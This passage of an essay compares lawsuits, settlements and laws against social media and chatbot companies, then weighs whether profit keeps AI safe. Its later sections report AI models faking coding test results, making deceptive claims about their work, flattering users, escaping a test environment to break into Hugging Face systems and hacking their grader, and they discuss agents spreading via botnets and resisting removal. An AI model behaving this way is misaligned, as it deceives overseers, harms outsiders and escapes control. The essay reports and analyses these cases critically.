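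| Fine over children's data or age checks | September 2006 (Xanga) | 2.6 | November 2024 (OpenAI, annulled in 2026) | 1.9 |
| Major injury suit over design | January 2022 | 18.0 | October 2024 | 1.9 |
| Dedicated American law | March 2023 (Utah) | 19.1 | May 2025 (New York) | 2.4 |
| Group of states sues | October 2023 | 19.7 | October 2026 | 3.9 |
| Verdict against a company | March 2026 | 22.1 | Not reached | – |
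| Public settlement that changes the design | August 2026 | 22.6 | Not reached | – |

In calendar time, the response to chatbots has been much faster than to social media. Even counting from Replika's launch in 2017, the first major injury suit took about seven years, far less than the 18 for social media.

Some rows compare somewhat different events. Megan Meier, a 13-year-old American, killed herself in 2006 after a fictitious boy she had met on MySpace turned on her. A neighbour had helped to invent him, so most people blamed the neighbour rather than the website's design. In the Chai case, a Belgian widow said her husband had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and no other user was involved. The laws differ too. Utah banned social media features that addict minors, but replaced the law before it took effect, and a federal judge blocked the replacement. New York's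 chatbot law requires much less and is in force.

### How social media reached a jury

For years, social media companies could invoke Section 230 against most injury claims, because the harmful material usually came from other users. In May 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously, and the court reasoned that they were suing over Snap's own design.

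That September the Wall Street Journal published internal research leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such issues. The research relied on girls' self-reports, so it was weak evidence that Instagram caused the harm, but it showed that the company had known of a possible problem.

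Four months later Tammy Rodriguez sued Meta and Snap over the suicide of her 11-year-old daughter. Many other families also sued, and in October 2022 a judicial panel sent the federal cases to one judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. A group of states sued Meta there on 24 October 2023. According to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which later settled that case, the states alleged that Meta had used its technology to "entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare" young people, misled the public about the dangers, and collected data from children under 13 in breach of federal law.

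The first verdict came in a separate case in New Mexico, where a jury found on 24 March 2026 that Meta had misled consumers about safety and harmed children, and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). The claims included enabling child sexual exploitation, so the penalty was only partly for keeping users hooked. The Durango Herald reports that the state had asked for more than five times as much, and that Meta's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading. Meta was worth $1.5 trillion, so the rise added about 200 times the penalty to its market value.

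A day later, a Los Angeles jury decided a case much closer to the complaints about chatbots. It found Meta and Google negligent over the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports an award of $6 million, half of it punitive, with Meta to pay 70%. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

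The award was tiny for companies of that size, but it strengthened the bargaining position of thousands of other plaintiffs. One school district received a $27 million settlement. The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget* (2026) calculates that paying the same amount to each of 1,300 districts would cost $35 billion. A second Los Angeles trial did not get past jury selection because Meta settled on 30 October and Snap on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* and its earlier report on Meta.

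### What Meta agreed to

The states' trial against Meta began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Eight days later Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general, after over two years of talks. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers quickly approved the deal.

Meta's settlement limits users under 18 to two hours a day on its apps and bars them from using the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The two hours cover Facebook and Instagram together, including any extra accounts Meta detects, but private messages are exempt (Meta, *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026). Teenagers will also get a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous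 use, and can choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems have not personalised.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Most of the settlement's terms last ten years.

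Meta will pay the states about $12 billion over those ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms. Meta gives a total of about $18 billion. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gets the same total by including a separate agreement with Texas, which probably explains why Meta's figure is higher. Even $17.1 billion is only about 0.9% a year of Meta's 2025 revenue, which Fortune (2026) reports as $201 billion. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, treats the payment much like a cost of doing business.

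### Why part of the money depends on rivals

Meta will pay the last $5 billion or so only if TikTok and YouTube adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pay comparable sums. Some of the states' accounts also include Snap. If the rivals agree, Meta's own daily limit will fall to one hour and its night-time block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

The clause addresses the trap between companies, in which one that restrains itself loses business to one that doesn't. Suppose a teenager wants four hours of social media a day. If only Meta has a limit, the teenager can spend two hours on Instagram and two on TikTok. Meta loses half of the teenager's time, and the total doesn't change. If Meta, TikTok and YouTube each allowed one hour, the teenager could spend at most three hours on them.

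TikTok and YouTube have no direct financial reason to agree, since each would have to pay about $5.3 billion and would receive nothing from Meta. The states do have a financial reason to press them, because if both accepted, the states would collect about $16 billion more from the three companies together. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, describes the clause as an "off-ramp" that lets the rivals avoid being sued later.

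Meta may well want to pay the $5.3 billion. Over ten years, that is about $530 million a year, or roughly a quarter of 1% of its 2025 revenue, which would be cheap if the deal stopped teenagers from moving to TikTok. Calvert reports the criticism that the deal is "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta is using the states to bind its competitors. Even if that is true, a rule that protects Meta from being undercut may also be the only kind that reduces teenagers' total use.

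States and cigarette makers faced the same problem in their 1998 settlement. Gioino (2026), in *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’*, explains that the cigarette companies could pay less if they lost market share to companies that had not signed. Meta's clause instead tries to bring rivals into the deal before it loses market share to them. Neither TikTok nor YouTube answered Gioino's request for comment on the day of the deal.

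A settlement with OpenAI could include a similar clause, so that the company did not lose users to a rival by making ChatGPT less flattering. This clause would be harder to write, because the companies would have to agree on a test of whether two chatbots were equally candid, whereas anyone can check whether two apps both stop after an hour. It would also have to cover small companion apps, not just the largest companies.

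### Counting use instead of years

ChatGPT gained users much faster than Facebook did, so four years of ChatGPT could expose more people to harm than four years of early Facebook. One way to adjust for this is to count user-years. A user-year is one person using the product regularly for a year.

The estimate below uses the companies' own user figures and assumes steady growth from each figure to the next. ChatGPT's figures count weekly users: 100 million in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, with no growth since. Facebook's figures count monthly users at the end of each year, which rose from 1 million in 2004 to 2.9 billion in 2021. Meta stopped publishing the figure after 2023, so the estimate holds it at 3.07 billion after that.

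| Milestone | Facebook user-years beforehand | ChatGPT user-years beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Widely reported suicide | 40 million | 6 million |
| Fine over children's data or age checks | 9 million | 210 million |
| Major injury suit | 21 billion | 200 million |
| Dedicated law | 24 billion | 410 million |
| Group of states sues | 26 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Verdict | 33 billion | Not reached after 1.9 billion |
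| Settlement that changes the design | 34 billion | Not reached after 1.9 billion |

Measuring by use instead of calendar time reverses the result only for fines. When regulators imposed the chatbot fine, ChatGPT had had over 20 times as much use as Facebook had when they imposed the early social media fine. That comparison is weak because the social media fine was against Xanga, a blogging network, at a time when MySpace was far bigger than Facebook. For lawsuits and laws, the response to chatbots is still well ahead. Facebook's monthly figures count more people than weekly ones would, which exaggerates its total, but halving that total would not change the result.

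Delay does more harm when a product grows fast. Facebook had accumulated about 54 million user-years four years after its launch, while ChatGPT has accumulated about 35 times as many. Roughly nine-tenths of ChatGPT's use has come since Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. An early lawsuit can protect most of a product's eventual users, but only if the product changes while the case is going on.

User-years measure use rather than harm, and most people ask ChatGPT for help with practical tasks. The estimate also leaves out Instagram and TikTok from the social media total, and Character.AI and Gemini from the chatbot total.

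### Time since the first lawsuit

The lead almost disappears if both clocks start with the first major injury suit.

| Months from the first major injury suit to | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated law | 14 | 7 |
| Group of states sues | 21 | 24 |
| Verdict | 50 | None after 25 |

Social media companies had not faced a verdict after 25 months either, so the action against chatbot companies is not behind. Families and states acted sooner against chatbot companies than they did against social media companies, but have since moved at about the same pace. If the first chatbot verdict also takes 50 months, it will come in December 2028. Even without growing, ChatGPT would by then have added another 2.4 billion user-years, more than all its use so far.

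The states may wait even longer. Their case against Meta took 34 months to settle, and at that pace the October 2026 suits against OpenAI would settle in August 2029. The suits may move faster because the Meta settlement could serve as a model, or more slowly because the eight states are suing in eight different courts.

### Why the lawsuits started sooner

The response to chatbots has been faster mainly because lawyers suing social media companies had already worked out how to sue over a product's design. In November 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers let families' claims about faults such as weak age checks and parental controls go ahead. Garcia's lawyers made similar claims the next year, and Judge Conway accepted several of them. Bernard and Hendrix find that the October state suits against OpenAI also follow the case against Meta in accusing the company of making false promises of safety and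 using children's data without proper consent.

The response to chatbots also involves many of the same people as the response to social media. The Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that brought the Rodriguez case, also represented the families suing Character.AI. Seven of the eleven states that had sued Character.AI or OpenAI by December 2026 were also plaintiffs in the federal case against Meta: Arizona, Idaho, Kansas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Oregon and West Virginia. On the day Meta settled, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

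Transcripts also give families suing chatbot companies an advantage. A family may never learn what a teenager saw in a personalised feed, so Haugen's leak greatly helped the social media cases. Mathias Habib's father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a flourishing life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The family could make this count without OpenAI's help, though it does not prove that ChatGPT caused the boy's death.

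The company responsible is also easier to identify. Jess Nall, a lawyer who defends technology companies, told Gioino that Meta has argued throughout that nobody can prove causation because young people use several platforms. Someone who confides in a chatbot may use only one. There is also usually no other user to blame, unlike in Megan Meier's case, so families suing chatbot companies did not have to wait for courts to find a way around Section 230.

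### Whether speed has brought correction

Chatbot companies changed their products for teenagers sooner after the first lawsuit than social media companies did. Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which make teenagers' accounts private by default and add other protections, in September 2024, 32 months after Rodriguez sued. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors 13 months after Garcia sued. It also went further than Meta by removing its app's main feature for minors, while Meta still lets teenagers use its app's main feature for two hours a day.

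But no public settlement or court order requires a chatbot company to keep such changes. Character.AI introduced its ban before it settled with the families (Fortune, 2026), and the settlement's terms are private. A new owner could lift the ban wherever state law allows. Meta must keep most of its promises for ten years, and its auditor can report directly to a committee of attorneys general. Social media took much longer to reach this point, but its teenage users now have the protection of enforceable commitments, which chatbot users lack.

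The Meta settlement also shows how little a company may have to change after years of litigation. It protects only minors and leaves infinite scrolling in place. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, judge that it could leave Meta's core recommendation business largely intact. It restricts how long teenagers can use the apps more than it changes what makes them hard to stop using. A chatbot settlement modelled on it might limit teenagers to an hour or two a day without making the chatbot any less flattering.

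The settlement is only three months old, so nobody can yet say whether it will reduce harm. The states could find out by comparing teenagers' mental health and total screen time, including time on apps that Meta doesn't own, before and after the limits begin. The public may learn less than the states do. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

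## What this implies for the hope that profit keeps AI safe

Outside pressure has changed chatbots most where the harm was visible and the fix cost the company little. This is mixed evidence for the more ambitious hope that companies pursuing profit will keep AI safe even when it becomes far more capable.

### The argument that safety pays

The argument assumes that customers reject AI that misbehaves and that a model is useful only if it does what people want. If both assumptions are true, a company that wants to sell more capable models must also make them safer. Profit will then pay for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

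*If your AI model is going to sell* (Belfield, 2023) praised OpenAI for investing in safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and urged other companies to do the same. Two years later OpenAI launched its flattering update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, so a company that is careful with one model may not be careful with the next. *Why AI safety should be for profit* relies less on customers, arguing that companies act when unsafe products bring lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and trouble keeping staff. Its example is cybersecurity, where a large industry grew up once data breaches became expensive.

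The strongest version of this hope comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI. In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), he expected governments, journalists, employees and company boards to become alarmed as AI approached human ability across most work. He argued that no company could then release a system that many experts thought might destroy humanity, just as no drug regulator would approve a medicine with that risk. Businesses would also refuse to use a model widely if it might break the law. A company could therefore own the world's most capable model and be unable to sell it. If sales would be worth $100 billion and there were a 50% chance that safety fears would block them, a convincing solution to the safety problem would be worth up to $50 billion.

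Aschenbrenner argued that safety would be profitable, but he did not think companies were already acting on this. He thought they were investing far too little in safety, and that their methods would fail once models produced work too complicated for people to check. Even if he is right that safety is profitable, companies may not realise it in time.

One reader objected that the market rewards models that appear to do what users want. Suppose a company can spend $1 billion to make a model look safe or $10 billion to make it safe. If customers and regulators can't tell the difference, sales are the same either way, and making the model look safe is cheaper. Whether profit keeps AI safe therefore depends on what people outside the company can detect and whether they mind.

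### Failures that buyers notice, miss or enjoy

The record of chatbots and coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) suggests that buyers' reactions make a large difference.

| Buyers' reaction | Example from current products | Possible example in more capable AI | Likely effect of sales pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| They notice the failure and dislike it | A coding agent fakes a test result | An agent deletes a customer's files | Reduces it |
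| They do not notice it | Flattery makes a user too sure of a decision | A model leaves a hidden flaw in work too long to check | Does little |
| They enjoy it | A chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel | An agent takes risks without stopping to ask permission | Preserves it or makes it worse |

Coding agents quickly became less prone to cheating on software tests. Programmers run these tests to check that a program works, and in early 2025 some agents cheated to pass them. If a test expected the answer 12, for example, an agent might write a program that always answered 12. The program then failed on any other problem, which annoyed the agent's paying users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, was prone to this. Three months later, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude 4 (a report on a model's abilities and risks) that the new models cheated this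 way about two-thirds less often on average.

OpenAI reported similar progress on a related fault. According to its GPT-5 system card of August 2025, the model made deceptive claims about its coding work in 17% of test cases, compared with 47% for o3, released that April. Both companies ran these tests themselves and designed them to provoke the fault, so the figures don't show how often it occurred in ordinary use. But no court or regulator had demanded the change.

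OpenAI also reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, where the share of sycophantic replies on its own tests fell to under 6%, from 14.5% for GPT-4o. The company could evidently reduce both sycophancy and faked test results, but customers responded differently. Users campaigned for the return of GPT-4o, and there was no such campaign over faked test results. Across the industry, Conlon and Schwardmann found no decline in sycophancy since 2024.

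Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, emphasises a technical obstacle. In comments reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he cites ChatGPT's continued sycophancy as a case of a model not doing what its developer told it to. The April 2025 update fits this account, but the GPT-5 figures suggest that OpenAI could cut flattery substantially once it tried, so weak demand for candour probably matters too.

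Even the success with coding agents was incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the agents tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Customers had pushed companies to reduce the cheating they could see in products, but that pressure did not stop far more capable systems from cheating more seriously on a test inside a laboratory.

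### Why more capable AI may be harder to correct

Hugging Face was not the customer in that evaluation, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a different product. Buyers pay for what an AI system does for them and have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers. The Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* argues that corporations pay for the costs they impose on others only when someone forces them to. Some victims of chatbots, such as Suzanne Adams, were also outsiders, but so far chatbots have mostly harmed their users. More capable AI could harm mostly outsiders, for instance if criminals used it to attack hospitals or power stations.

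The losses could also exceed what any company can pay. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single funding round, according to the Financial Times, and even all of that money might not cover the damage. The judgment-proof problem, which can make a small companion app careless, could affect the largest AI companies too.

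Companies have corrected chatbots by trial and error, sometimes withdrawing a version after users complained. But no company could withdraw a system that had copied itself onto computers around the world and resisted removal. Developers would need to find the fault before it spread, and their tests may not reveal it. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

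A race to automate AI research may be more dangerous than competition over flattery. A chatbot company gains little by adding flattery to an already agreeable product. A company that automates AI research could gain much more, because each model would help build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of disappearing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. The Financial Times expects investors to add to the pressure by pushing aside executives who are too cautious.

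Amodei thinks companies can also compete to be safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to explain their reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" has an advantage over customer pressure because AI researchers understand dangers that customers never see. But employees don't always prevail, as OpenAI's release of its flattering update showed.

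Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but doubts the wider strategy. Anthropic has more influence when it leads the industry, but trying to lead also encourages rivals to build powerful AI sooner. If even the most careful company is not careful enough, copying it will not make the others safe. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* argues that safety need not conflict with profit, but accepts that profit alone is unlikely to lead companies to solve the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human existence.

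### Why it may be easier to correct

Markets may also be unusually bad at correcting the harms of chatbots. Business customers check an agent's results more carefully than lonely people check whether a chatbot's compliments are deserved. They employ engineers, negotiate contracts and lose money when an agent makes a mistake. A company that wants to sell agents to banks has to make them reliable enough to trust, and much of that work also makes them safer.

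These checks weaken as the work becomes harder to understand. Aschenbrenner gave the example of a model that writes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for people to review. A business could still test whether the software worked, but might miss a security flaw that appeared only under rare conditions. It would also be checking for harm to itself, and might not notice or care about harm to others.

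Dangerous failures can also be more obvious than flattery, because a hacked company has every reason to complain while a flattered user goes away happy. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack publicly and reported it to the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI. Mowshowitz says Sam Altman said the company had at least partly halted work to deal with its alignment problems. OpenAI took the possible signs of emotional dependence in its 2025 study with MIT much less seriously.

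Governments may also respond sooner to large dangers. In July, members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called recent reports of agents cheating tests and hacking companies "a warning shot to us all" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

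But an alarmed government does not always act. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) recounts that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium that month and said AI companies had a corporate responsibility to make their products safe. LawAI also cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The attention Aschenbrenner predicted has largely arrived, but his further prediction that companies would be unable to deploy powerful AI without convincing evidence of its safety has not come true so far.

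### Making companies pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of something far worse, to make companies take catastrophic risks into account before a catastrophe happens. Ordinary damages cannot do this, because after a large enough disaster the company could not pay and there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit.

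Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 million, but no court could collect $10 trillion afterwards. Suppose the release also carries a 1% chance of a related accident that does $20 million of harm. Ordinary damages for the accident would cost the company $200,000 on average. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the accident occurred, the company would expect to pay another $10 million, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe.

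Weil would combine these awards with strict liability and compulsory insurance. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. The required insurance would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

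The punitive award in the example is 50 times the compensation, far above the ratio the Supreme Court normally allows. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that current American law falls short, partly because victims usually have to prove negligence. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened. If the chance were one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the award would rise from $1 billion to $100 billion. Experts disagree enormously about such risks, and Soares says some put the chance that AI will destroy civilization at 2% to 20% and others at 90% or more.

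Companies might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the example, a $2 million safeguard that halved the chance of the accident would save the company $5.1 million on average, even if it left the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Weil concedes the danger in a reply to a reader. He would base punitive damages on how much preventing the accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That makes sense in principle, but the court would have to estimate another number.

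Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates advanced AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that companies create risks for other people without bearing the cost. Liability also doesn't require officials to know in advance which precautions work best.

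The chatbot lawsuits support the critics' argument that correction comes too slowly, since none has reached a verdict and the danger Amodei describes could arrive within months. Companies can respond to the prospect of damages before any verdict, but only if they believe courts will impose them. A legislature could create that expectation by writing Weil's rules into law. The insurance requirement would work soonest, if insurers were willing to offer cover.

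Amodei also wants to keep liability, but in a weaker form, closer to negligence than to Weil's strict liability. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety regulations should not protect them from lawsuits. Amodei says liability is not enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees, because the incentives "do not line up".

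### What the industry is asking for

People who would profit from faster AI progress have begun to ask for ways to limit it. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. It says companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

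The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. According to early counts reproduced by Mowshowitz, about 10% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind division. SpaceX's AI division was notably absent. The letter shows that senior people in the industry doubt that competition will leave them enough time to make AI safe. Most employees did not sign, so it doesn't show what the typical AI worker thinks.

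Soares thought the letter understated the danger. He objected that its opening line merely says a better future is "not guaranteed", and he argued that security measures and oversight would do little to control an AI that was rapidly improving itself.

Amodei went further than the letter in September by calling for a slower pace of progress. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

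1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to test the models and undergo audits.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without adequate human control. Companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next.
5. The government would be able to slow the development of the most advanced AI, for example by blocking a training run or a release.

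Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could detect problems that customers cannot see, which would address a major weakness of relying on the market. But the plan concerns large-scale dangers and would do little about everyday flattery. Anthropic said in an earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that states should remain free to regulate child safety and consumer protection.

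David Sacks, who helped shape the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, has led the opposition. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that the companies should go ahead and slow down, and "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission (Saunders). He wants product liability, rather than government approval, to keep AI companies in check, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). His position is close to the product-defect view, applied to the most powerful models.

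Sacks is right that a company can take some precautions alone, as Anthropic did with its evaluators. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Product liability does not solve this problem if the worst harms are too large for any company to pay for.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would use regulation to protect itself from competitors. He objected that its rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which he said was about a hundredth of the computing used for leading models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his concern that the costs would be harder for smaller developers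 to bear than for rich ones.

The suspicion is reasonable, and some supporters of regulation share it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public.

However, parts of the plan would not help a company seeking protection. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would let injured people sue companies that had followed every rule. Congress could keep the plan and reduce the risk of capture by raising the computing threshold, paying for small developers' audits, and having the government, not the companies, choose the evaluators.
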